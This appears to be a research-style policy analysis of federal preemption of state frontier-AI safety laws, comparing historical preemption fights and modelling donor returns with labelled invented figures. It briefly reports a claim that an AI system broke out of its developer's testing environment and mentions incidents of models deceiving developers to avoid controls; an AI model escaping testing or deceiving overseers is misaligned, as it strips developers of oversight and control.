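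For the safety side, the federal duties would partly make up for the loss of the state laws because they are stronger in several respects. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California and New York require a report only after death or injury. Large developers would need a compliance audit every year, which neither state requires. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so the fine for a four-day violation could exceed the maximum under either state's law. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, whereas the states let each company set its own. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce the federal duties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs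 on hold.

The danger is that states could lose their powers without adequate federal duties replacing them. Section 9 would preempt state laws even if the Commerce Department missed its deadline for writing rules or set very weak standards. The department could also raise the thresholds that determine which companies have federal duties. Because Section 9 protects every company that builds an AI model, however small, from state regulation, nobody could then require a company below the new thresholds to disclose how it manages catastrophic risks.

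A court ruling could create a similar gap. If a judge struck down the federal duties but left Section 9 in force, neither level would have disclosure rules. The LessWrong critique calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review. The bill also overrides some state liability law outside Section 9, by giving licensed auditors immunity from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed.

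A floor would remove most of these dangers, because a state could respond to weak federal standards by keeping or passing stronger ones. Its main weakness is that someone must decide what counts as "more protective". For example, the RAISE Act might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but lack its audit requirement. New York might lose the whole act if courts compared the two laws in full, but it would probably keep the deadline if they compared each provision. Broadband Breakfast raised the related question of who would decide. A regulator appointed by a president who dislikes state AI laws could use a loosely worded floor to block stronger state laws.

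### The case for one standard and the case for state authority

Supporters of a national standard usually argue first that, without one, a developer serving the whole country may have to follow 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", and California Democrat Scott Peters argues against "a fifty-state patchwork". The technology trade group CCIA is also pressing for a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

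This cost is still small for frontier safety, because a company can mostly comply by following the strictest of the three state laws. The argument is stronger for AI laws in general, which cover subjects as varied as hiring and chatbots.

National security is a better argument for federal control. The federal government has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state agency will never see, and it can act against a dangerous model across the country at once. Republican representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and an incident like that concerns the whole country. These points support strong federal powers, but they don't justify ending Illinois's audits.

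There is also a democratic argument for preemption. When developers follow California's rules everywhere, California's legislators are in effect making policy for people in Ohio who can't vote them out, whereas Congress represents both states. But Congress has not yet made a policy of its own to replace California's.

The main argument for state authority is that states can act faster than Congress. California went from a vetoed bill to a signed law in a year, while Congress has considered AI legislation for several years without passing a comparable one. States can also try things that Congress later copies. Illinois legislators added independent audits in May 2026, and IAPP observed that by June the federal draft had an expanded version of them. A federal ceiling on state rules would have prevented Illinois from trying those audits.

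States also provide a backup when federal enforcement fails. A new president can stop enforcing a rule almost immediately, as happened with the Biden administration's chip export limits. Fifty attorneys general are harder to change all at once. But a state office with eight employees can't do as much as a well-funded federal agency could.

The disagreement is therefore about how strong the federal law would be and how long it would stay strong. A safety donor who trusted Congress to pass demanding rules, fund them and update them as AI improves could accept a ceiling in exchange. But people who want strong rules rarely trust Congress that much, and a ceiling without an expiration date requires a lot of trust. The June draft covered more subjects than the July bill, but it was safer in this respect because of its three-year limit. States would have regained their powers automatically if Congress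 did nothing.

### What changes in January

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, it will expire and its sponsors will have to start again. Trahan plans to pursue legislation that would require independent experts to evaluate leading models and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

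A Republican-style moratorium on state AI laws now has little chance of passing. But Trump can veto a bill that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further, and Democrats will be far short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Most likely, neither side will get the law it wants in the next two years, which would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force.

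A compromise could still change that. If Democrats want testing requirements that Trump will sign, the obvious concession is some preemption, and three House Democrats have already backed a bill with a ceiling. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who favored compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that must pass every year. He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. A law written quickly after a disaster might have strong safeguards, but Congress would have little time to examine its preemption clause.

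The argument was still going on in December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a panel where Fiefia, EPIC's Butler and CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, offered competing views. The dispute does not follow party lines. Fiefia, a Republican legislator whose own bill died under pressure from a Republican White House, has as much reason to defend state authority as a Democrat in California.

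### What the fight has cost

Neither side reports its spending on preemption separately, so any total is a rough estimate. The clearest figure on the industry side is $10 million, the amount Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced for a campaign for a national framework. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. If a tenth of that was for work on preemption, and 2026 was similar, lobbying adds about $26 million over two years.

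The safety side spent much less on lobbying. If five groups each spent $310,000 a year, the amount the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported for 2025, and devoted half of it to preemption, the total would be about $1.5 million over two years. A tenth of Anthropic's federal lobbying spending would add roughly $1 million.

Election spending is harder to assign. Leading the Future says it wants a national rulebook, so a generous count would include everything its network spent on congressional races. It would also include the $26.4 million that Public First's super PACs spent.

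| | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated campaign | $10M | No figure; ARI's ads had no published price |
| Estimated share of lobbying, 2025 and 2026 | $26M | $2.5M |
| Total without elections | $36M | $2.5M |
| All independent expenditures on congressional races | $37M | $26M |
| Total with elections | $73M | $29M |

The industry side has probably spent more under either count, by a factor of between 2 and 15. The lower totals depend heavily on the guess that a tenth of lobbying concerned preemption, and they leave out whatever Public First Action spent on issue ads and lobbying. The higher totals certainly overstate the cost, because both networks had other reasons to support candidates. The industry also got some of its most effective help for free, since taxpayers paid for the Justice Department's lawsuit against Colorado.

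The industry side's spending has not produced a federal statute. The safety side helped stop two attempts to pass one. The leading House bill also moved from a broad moratorium to three subjects and then to a proposed floor, though the safety side can't take all the credit for the last step. Trahan proposed the floor 16 days after an election that gave Democrats control of Congress, and that result probably strengthened her position more than any advertisement did.

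The safety side also spent less fighting the 2025 moratorium because it had allies who did not need money from AI safety donors. These attorneys general, consumer groups and legislators worried mostly about children, fraud and their states' own powers. The people drafting federal bills seem to have noticed, as both the White House framework and the FRONTIER Act exempt child safety laws and general consumer protection, leaving catastrophic-risk laws among the main targets. If a future bill satisfies those allies, safety groups will have to pay for much more of the opposition themselves.

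## What earlier preemption fights did to state victories

Congress has overridden state rules on new products many times, often because the companies selling those products asked it to. Car makers fought California's pollution rules in the early 1960s, but within a few years they were lobbying for federal ones.

### Why industries ask for federal law

E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian explained this reversal in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). Environmental groups were too weakly organized in the 1960s to win much in Congress, but pollution rules could pass in individual states. Once several states were considering their own rules, car makers risked having to build different cars for different states, to standards that any legislature could tighten. Even companies that would have preferred no rules were better off with one federal rule that displaced the state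 ones. On this account, the first federal car standards owed more to the industry's fear of state rules than to environmental groups' influence in Congress.

After losing in California, car companies argued that Los Angeles smog was a special case and that other states didn't need to copy California's rules. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering rules, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins's history of preemption for the Carnegie Endowment, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025).

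In 1990, Jonathan Macey asked why Congress ever leaves a subject to the states. He assumed that members of Congress do whatever wins them the most political support. Leaving a subject to the states can win them support when an interest group has invested heavily in one state's rules, as corporate lawyers have in Delaware's company law. It can also do so when local preferences differ widely, or when an issue is so divisive that any federal decision would make enemies. Frontier AI fits only the last of these conditions well, because a model is the same product in every state and no powerful group depends on keeping SB 53.

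State victories raise the amount an industry will spend in Washington, which is their main consequence for donors. Suppose each state law costs an industry $10 million a year, and a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of a federal override by ten percentage points. With one state law in force, the campaign is worth $1 million a year to the industry. With ten, it is worth $10 million a year, though it need not cost more to run. Companies will also count laws they expect other states to pass. The side that won in the states pays to resist that campaign, an expense that state campaign budgets don't include.

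The same pressure can give that side something to bargain with. DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, used climate policy to show how state rules can lead both sides to demand a federal law at once, industry for relief from the states and environmentalists for wider coverage. Hills (2007) made a related argument in *Against Preemption*, that state laws improve debate in Congress because businesses that want uniform rules have to raise subjects members would rather avoid.

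Nutrition labeling is the best example of a good preemption bargain. In the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. State officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. But Congress wrote tough rules in 1990 and let states enforce but not change them, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a rival explanation for much of environmental law. It argues that heavily industrialized states were already regulating pollution successfully and wanted federal minimum standards to burden competitors in cleaner, less developed states. Local industry and labor could support those standards along with environmentalists. This explanation fits factories, which can move to a state with weaker rules, better than it fits cars, which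 are sold nationwide. It also explains little about AI, since moving to Texas would not free a developer from California's law.

### Labels on genetically modified food

The fight over labels for genetically modified (GM) food began with ballot measures, and food and biotechnology companies spent heavily to defeat them.

| Ballot measure | Spent against labels | Spent for labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
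| California, 2012 | About $46M | About $9M | Failed, 49% to 51% |
| Washington, 2013 | About $22M | About $8M | Failed, 49% to 51% |
| Oregon, 2014 | About $21M | About $8M | Failed by 837 votes |
| Colorado, 2014 | About $17M | About $1M | Failed, roughly 35% to 65% |

The companies spent about $106 million on the four campaigns, four times as much as their opponents, and won every vote. They did worse in state legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same. On May 8, 2014, Vermont, which has fewer than 700,000 people, enacted one without that condition. Its legislators had spent two years on the bill and heard from more than 100 people, according to Daloz's testimony to Congress (2015).

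Manufacturers sued over Vermont's law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* recounts. A federal judge refused to block the law and rejected the claim that existing federal statutes overrode it. The companies therefore needed a new federal statute before July 1, 2016, when the law would take effect.

The House passed their preferred version, with voluntary labels, in July 2015. It failed in the Senate the following March, well short of the 60 votes it needed. The leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee proposed a compromise on June 23, just over a week before the deadline. It made disclosure mandatory but let manufacturers choose between text, a symbol and an electronic link, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016). It exempted restaurants and very small manufacturers.

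This version passed the Senate by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. In the House, 81 Democrats and 36 Republicans voted against it (Arnold & Porter, *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect*, 2016). President Obama signed it on July 29, when Vermont's law had been in force for 28 days. Vermont's attorney general soon announced that the state would stop enforcing its law (Gerrard, *Vermont will not enforce GMO labeling law*, 2016).

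The National Law Review's *Forget About Vermont!* explains that the federal law displaced any state rule on GM labels that was not identical to the federal one. But no federal rule existed yet. The law gave the Agriculture Department two years to write one, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. For more than five years, no government in the United States required a general label for GM food.

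Federal lobbying may have cost the industry about as much as the ballot campaigns. The Environmental Working Group, which supported labels, found that food and biotechnology interests reported spending about $101 million in 2015 in lobbying filings that mentioned GM labeling. Those filings also covered other subjects, so the amount spent on labeling was lower, perhaps much lower. Even the full $101 million was less than the companies had spent on four ballot measures, and the resulting federal law covered all 50 states.

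Labeling supporters still made some gains. Shoppers in the other 49 states eventually got a new disclosure requirement, though a weak one. Many companies had also printed new labels for national use to satisfy Vermont, and the law firm Keller and Heckman thought some might keep them. JD Supra noted that a separate Vermont rule on calling food "natural" may have survived, since the federal law didn't mention that term.

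### California's spam law

Email marketers got their federal law even faster. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) counts 36 states with anti-spam laws by 2003. Of these, 22 required labels such as "ADV" in the subject line, and 26 let recipients sue.

Delaware banned unsolicited bulk email advertising in 1999 without provoking Congress. In September 2003 the governor of California, which had far more consumers, signed a law that would bar marketers from January 1, 2004 from emailing Californians without their consent. The law also let individuals sue, according to *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003).

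Congress had failed to pass dozens of spam bills (Law Journal Newsletters, *CAN SPAM Act*, 2004). Marketers then lobbied it to pass one before California's spam law took effect (Archie, *Spam Gets Canned Federal Anti-Spam Law to Take Effect January 1*, 2003). President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, twelve weeks after California's governor signed the state law.

The act let companies email anyone until that person opted out. It gave recipients no right to sue and left most enforcement to the FTC, which got no extra money or staff. It went further than many state laws by adding criminal penalties for tricks such as hacking into computers to send spam. State bans on false or deceptive email survived, according to Holland & Knight (2003).

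An email security company found that 97% of spam in 2004 violated the act. That is poor evidence that California's law would have worked better, since spammers who ignored a federal law could have ignored a state one, and Coyne acknowledges that spam is hard to trace. The clearer loss was that California never got to test its consent rule and states could no longer try anything similar.

### Vehicle emissions and California's waiver

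California did much better with cars. Congress authorized federal emission standards in 1965 and overrode state standards for new cars in 1967, but it let California seek a waiver to set stricter ones. Other states later gained the right to adopt California's standards.

The early federal laws were modest, but Ahlers argues in *Origins of the Clean Air Act* that they laid the legal groundwork for the Clean Air Act of 1970. That law required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars. Elliott and his coauthors attributed its strictness to President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger, competing for credit on the environment. The car makers had asked for one national regulator, and a few years later that regulator had much stronger powers than they wanted.

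California's arrangement lasted for decades. The state received more than 100 waivers in 58 years, and 17 other states and Washington, D.C., adopted at least some of its rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Until 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had denied only one waiver, in 2008, and revoked only one, which the next administration restored.

In June 2025 Congress repealed three waivers, including one for California's clean-car rules. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that waivers are not rules, according to Climate Case Chart. A year later the EPA began sending Congress older waivers, starting with four that covered cars and small engines, the California Attorney General said. A judge temporarily blocked this in September 2026,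 calling it "gamesmanship", Inside Climate News reported in *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

An exemption for existing state AI laws could be vulnerable in the same way. It would be safer if the federal statute itself granted the exemption, without requiring an agency's repeated approval.

### Data breaches and privacy

In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and it took effect in July 2003. Every other state had followed by 2018. Congress has passed breach rules for particular industries, such as health care, but never a general law to replace the state ones. Companies can handle the differences between state laws fairly easily, because a single notice can often satisfy several states.

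California's consumer privacy law is a more useful comparison for donors because one person largely paid for the campaign. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, spent about $3 million to put a privacy measure on the 2018 ballot. He withdrew it after legislators passed a similar law, which took effect in January 2020. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

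The theory predicts a federal privacy law by now, and companies have asked for one. Kerry (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, calls comprehensive privacy bills a springtime ritual in the House in recent election years. In 2022 a bipartisan bill passed committee 53 to 2 but never reached a House vote, after then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it protected Californians less than their own law did.

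The latest attempt, the SECURE Data Act, would override almost all state privacy laws. Industry groups welcomed it as a way to end conflicting requirements, and Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, helped draft it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. A House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill in June, StateScoop reported. By September, experts thought Congress was very unlikely to pass a privacy law in 2026 (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

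State privacy laws have survived mostly because Congress can't agree on a replacement. Members of Congress from states with strong laws object to a federal law that would weaken their states' protections, and each additional state law gives more members a reason to object.

### How the state laws fared

| State action | How long it stood | Federal law by comparison | State content that survived |
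|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont's GM labels, 2014 | 28 days in force; almost 27 months after enactment | Weaker | Mandatory disclosure in a diluted form; perhaps the "natural" rule |
| California's spam law, 2003 | Never took effect | Weaker on consent and lawsuits, with new criminal penalties | Bans on false or deceptive email |
| California's vehicle standards, 1960s | Waivers since 1967; Congress repealed three in 2025, which states are challenging | Much stricter from 1970, but often weaker than California's | Most of it for decades, with other states copying it |
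| Nutrition label proposals, late 1980s | Mostly bills when Congress acted in 1990 | Strong | State enforcement, but no power to set different rules |
| California's breach notices, 2002 | In force since July 2003 | No general federal law | All; every state now has a law |
| California's consumer privacy law, 2018 | In force since January 2020 | No general federal law | All; 22 states had privacy laws by June 2026 |

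In two of the six cases, Congress quickly replaced a state law with a weaker federal one. This one-in-three rate is not a reliable estimate of the chance that Congress would do the same to a state AI law. Even if the six cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 78%.

These cases are not a random sample, because overrides produce lawsuits and histories, while the many state laws that Congress ignores leave little trace. In *The Role of State Law in an Era of Federal Preemption*, Dwyer found that Congress rarely preempts state environmental policy explicitly, because it needs the states' staff and technical knowledge. Requests for preemption are common, however. The public health scholar Michaels (2007) described one industry after another seeking federal regulation, in some cases to escape stricter state rules. A reliable estimate of how often such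 requests succeed would require a list of all of them and their outcomes.

### Where AI differs

SB 53 has been in force longer than Vermont's food labeling law or California's spam law was. Food companies and email marketers used those laws' start dates to press Congress to act quickly, but SB 53 took effect 11 months ago and Congress has not overridden it.

Congress is also more divided over AI preemption than it was over CAN-SPAM, which passed almost unanimously, or the GM labeling law, which won 63 votes in the Senate. AI preemption currently looks more like the fight over privacy preemption, with a Democratic Congress about to face a Republican president. AI companies are divided too, since Anthropic helps fund the safety side.

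The argument that state rules conflict is weaker for frontier AI than it was for email. In 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democratic sponsor of CAN-SPAM, defended preemption by saying that email "is not a medium that respects, or even recognizes, state borders". Coyne sees the same argument in today's complaints about a patchwork of AI laws. But the 36 spam laws differed widely, while the three frontier AI laws are similar, so the second and third add less to a developer's costs than in the $10 million example.

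Vermont's law was easy to attack because most experts saw no additional risk in GM food. AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, but many take it seriously, so opponents can't dismiss SB 53 on the same grounds.

Other differences favor Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for model development. They also find that Congress is most likely to preempt state laws after they start to conflict but before they become entrenched. Breach notification passed that stage once every state had a law. Frontier AI, with laws in three states, may be entering it. If so, the next few state victories could give the industry more reason to spend in Washington before enough states have laws to make an override difficult.

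## Comparing the return on state and federal spending

State laws on frontier AI are cheaper to win than a federal law would probably be, but they cover less and Congress can override them. A donor can weigh these differences with one formula:

R = (Δp ÷ C) × B × S

- R is the return, the expected benefit per dollar spent.
- Δp is how much the campaign raises the chance that the law passes. Ten percentage points is 0.10.
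- C is the campaign's cost.
- B is the benefit of the law while it is in force, as a fraction of the benefit of a strong federal law.
- S is the share of the period that the law stays in force, on average.

C/Δp is the cost per unit of influence, and the formula adjusts that cost for how good the law is and how long it lasts.

For a state law, S depends on the risk of preemption. If that risk stays the same for as long as the law survives, then:

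S = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT)

T is the length of the period in years, which should cover the time in which the donor thinks the law could prevent harm. The yearly preemption risk, h, is a continuous rate, so a value of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of preemption within a year. The chance that the law is still in force after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718, and S is the average of that chance over the whole period.

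### An invented example

The inputs below are made up to show how the formula works.

| | State campaign | Federal campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $2 million | $20 million |
| Rise in the chance of success (Δp) | 10 points | 5 points |
| Benefit of the law (B) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Yearly preemption risk (h) | 0.2 | None |
| Period (T) | 5 years | 5 years |
| Share of the period in force (S) | 0.63 | 1 |
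| Return per $1 million (R) | 0.019 | 0.0025 |

The state campaign returns about 7.6 times as much per dollar as the federal campaign. But if the state campaign adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, its return falls to 0.0019, and the federal campaign returns about a third more.

Changing one number at a time gives the points at which the two campaigns are equally good:

- The state campaign adds 1.3 points instead of 10.
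- The state campaign costs about $15 million instead of $2 million.
- The state law is worth 0.08 of a federal law instead of 0.6.
- The federal campaign adds 38 points instead of 5.
- The yearly preemption risk is 2.4 instead of 0.2, so the state law lasts five months on average.

SB 53 has already lasted more than twice as long as those five months.

The example favors the federal law because it assumes the law has full effect for all five years. If Congress acted two years later than the state, the federal law would cover only three of the five years, and the state return would be nearly 13 times as high as the federal return. A federal agency could also stop enforcing the law, as the Commerce Department did with its chip export rule.

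### Preemption risk and the effect of money

The next table gives the state return as a multiple of the federal return, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly preemption risk | S | State campaign adds 10 points | Adds 3 points | Adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

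Raising the preemption risk eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4, only halves the estimated return on state spending, whereas a tenfold error in estimating what the money achieves changes that return tenfold.

Mistakes of that size are plausible. *Epistemic spot check* rebuilt Neyman's model of the Bores race with ranges for most inputs. Its 50% range for the cost of one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, an 11-fold spread, while the spread in Neyman's own estimate was about fourfold. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of winning one more vote. For preemption alone to reduce the state return by a factor of 11, state laws would have to last less than six months on average.

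A campaign for a law is harder to model than a primary. The replication stops at the election result and doesn't estimate how a winner would affect legislation. A state campaign also has to get a bill through committees, two chambers and a governor, and no one has measured how much $2 million changes the odds of passage.

The state campaign can have the higher return even if its effect is uncertain. A donor who thinks it is equally likely to add one point or ten should use the average, 5.5 points, which still gives a state return about four times the federal one. The federal campaign's estimate of five points could be just as wrong, because even $20 million may do little when Congress isn't ready to act. In September 2026, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds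 us all’* (2026).

Estimates of the preemption risk are rough too. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a play-money prediction market, put the chance at 38% in November 2025 and 24% by March 2026. Those prices imply yearly risks of about 0.43 and 0.34, and values of S of 0.41 and 0.48. At either price, the state campaign in the example would return at least 4.9 times as much as the federal one. The market had very few traders. It also counts any federal law that preempts or penalizes some state AI rules, so its prices overstate the risk to SB 53.

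The risk of preemption also changes with each election. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as an opening for a light-touch federal law. Such a law could well include preemption, so divided government lowers the risk without removing it.

The timing of the risk matters as well as its size. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.05 until the next president takes office in January 2029 and 0.3 for the three years after that. The law then has a 37% chance of surviving all five years, the same as with a constant yearly risk of 0.2, but S rises from 0.63 to 0.74 because any override would probably come later.

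### What survives an override

The formula so far counts no benefit from a state law once Congress overrides it, but the federal law may copy part of the state law. If the federal law keeps a share k of the state law's benefit, S in the formula becomes S + k(1 − S). With k at 0.5, the state return in the example rises from 7.6 to 9.8 times the federal return.

The June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have kept much of California's SB 53. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found that the draft took some transparency provisions almost word for word from the California law. State attorneys general would also have shared enforcement with the federal government, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

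Other parts would have changed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to avoid controls. It also used California's deadline for most incident reports rather than the shorter one in New York and Illinois. But it did not limit mandatory reporting to incidents that caused actual harm.

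The share k could even exceed 1, because a federal agency may be able to enforce the same text more effectively. Bullock points out that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and generally. California has no realistic way to demand more, but the draft would have given the Commerce Department one.

A state campaign deserves credit only for content that the federal law would otherwise have lacked. Also, k does not account for laws that states have not passed yet. Bullock considers those future laws the larger loss, because worsening risks could make much stronger state laws possible between 2027 and 2029.

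A time limit on preemption would reduce both losses. The June draft had a three-year limit, which the July bill dropped. In the example, that limit would raise S from 0.63 to 0.70, because a state law overridden early in the five years would come back into force before they ended.

### Protecting many state laws at once

A donor can also spend at the federal level to stop a preemption bill. The return then depends on the combined benefit of all the state laws the bill would override, so the same campaign becomes more valuable as states pass more of these laws.

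In another invented example, several state laws are together worth 0.7 of a federal law, and a bill would cancel them for four of the next five years. A $5 million campaign lowers the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points. Its return per $1 million is 0.05 ÷ 5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.0056. That is more than twice the return on the $20 million campaign for a federal law, but less than a third of the return on the first state campaign.

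Campaigning for the next state law may return less. If that law mostly repeats existing ones and adds only 0.1 of a federal law's benefit, a $2 million campaign for it returns about 0.003 per $1 million. Defending the existing laws would then be a better use of the money.

How much a defensive campaign protects depends on the bill it opposes. Bullock thought the June draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law, Colorado's replacement for its AI Act and some California privacy rules, as well as the three frontier laws. The July bill is narrower, so stopping it would save fewer laws. If a bill keeps half the benefit of the laws it overrides, the return on stopping it halves. If it would protect people better than the state laws do, stopping it would do harm.

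### State legislators who reach Congress

Money spent on state legislators can later bring a return at the federal level. Scott Wiener is the clearest example. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* based its case for supporting his run for Congress mainly on his work in the California legislature.

Some members of Congress go on to higher office. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman guessed that Bores, if elected to the House, would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president.

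Still, this is an expensive way to get allies into Congress. Suppose one in 20 state legislators eventually gets there. Outside spending on a California seat averages $1.4 million, so supporting 20 legislators at that rate would cost $28 million for one expected member of Congress. Some would have won without the money, so the cost per additional member is higher. The chance of reaching Congress adds most to the value of supporting the few legislators who write major AI bills, because they are more likely than most to run for Congress and to work on AI if they win.

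### When the two levels help each other and when they compete

State campaigns and federal defense complement each other, meaning spending on one raises the return on the other. If a defensive campaign cuts the yearly risk of preemption from 0.2 to 0.1, S rises from 0.63 to 0.79, and each dollar spent on state laws returns about a quarter more. State laws also raise the return on the defensive campaign by giving it more to protect.

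State laws can also make a campaign for a federal law easier. Congress can copy text that companies already follow, and it is harder for opponents to claim that the rules are unworkable. SB 53's language appeared in the federal draft within nine months of Newsom signing the bill.

But a federal law with a ceiling would cancel part of what the state campaigns won, so a donor who funds both a new state law and a federal ceiling is partly paying to replace the state law with the federal one. A federal floor avoids most of this problem.

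State victories can also increase the risk of preemption by giving industry more reason to lobby Congress. Suppose existing state laws are worth 0.6 of a federal law, and a new state law adds 0.1 but raises the yearly risk of preemption from 20% to 25%. The greater risk to the existing laws cancels nearly two-thirds of the new law's expected benefit. If the new law added only 0.05, it would do more harm than good.

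A donor with $2 million should spend it where the return is highest, not split it just because state and federal campaigns help each other. The best opportunities run out as spending grows. In the original example, a second $2 million state campaign offers a better return than the $20 million federal campaign only if its law adds at least 0.08 of a federal law's benefit. New York's final RAISE Act, which largely duplicates SB 53, may be close to that threshold.

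Some money can't move freely between the state and federal levels. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Donating employees gave an average of more than $12,500 each, not far below the $14,000 needed to give both Bores and Wiener the legal maximum. Someone who has given both the maximum can't use another $10,000 to give them more of the same early help. That money could still go to a state candidate, so the two levels compete less for this donor's money than for a super PAC's.

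### What donors have published

The best-known donor analyses rank candidates and types of organization without separating state from federal spending. In an October 2025 post on Bores, Neyman rated relationship-building with current members of Congress as the next-best kind of opportunity, and a couple of other candidates as two to ten times worse than Bores. Neyman also compared an $8.5 million campaign with training people for AI policy careers, at a guessed cost of $500,000 to $1 million per additional career. The post left out most political options because Neyman considered them too sensitive to publish, so the ranking isn't evidence that state campaigns did badly.

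In a reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. That would favor spending on elections over lobbying, but the reply gives no calculation and doesn't separate state from federal spending. It also predates the tens of millions of dollars that AI groups put into the 2026 elections, which probably reduced the value of another dollar there.

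*The $100 Million Tell*, a 2025 essay, argues directly for state spending. Safety donors had paid for research and fellowships while neglecting the organizations that get state bills passed. The essay proposes a small team in each important state, with a director, a policy analyst, a communications lead, perhaps an organizer and a contract lobbying firm. A central office would supply the teams with legal templates, advertising and training.

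The essay gives no budget. A team of four and the lobbying firm would cost about $780,000 a year, assuming $150,000 per person, including overhead, and $15,000 a month for the firm. Two years of that, plus some advertising, would come close to the rough $2 million estimate for SB 53.

### The case for each level

The best argument for state spending is that states have passed laws. Bullock, who favors a strong federal system, agrees that state laws have been much easier to pass. They also come sooner, which matters most to donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years. *The $100 Million Tell* adds that state disclosure rules produce the incident data and working relationships that later regulation will need.

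The essay is less convincing when it treats the industry's new super PACs as proof that the main contest is in the states. Leading the Future later spent most of its disclosed election money on federal races. Heavy spending by opponents shows that they think a result matters, but it may also make that result more expensive to change.

The case for federal spending depends mainly on B, the benefit of the law. Bullock argues that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to regulate frontier AI in detail, and that it needs years to build that capacity. Illinois, for example, has no explicit power to write rules for AI auditors. The companies they audit will pay them, so without such rules auditors may compete to be lenient. The June draft would have had a federal agency license auditors and set conflict-of-interest rules.

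The federal government is already acting without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that improvised decisions like this will continue unless Congress creates a proper process, which a state law can't provide.

Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025) warn in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* that states may be less able to resist industry pressure and that relying on them weakens American leadership on AI abroad. The late cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act support the first concern. But Congress has faced pressure from the same companies and has passed no comparable law.

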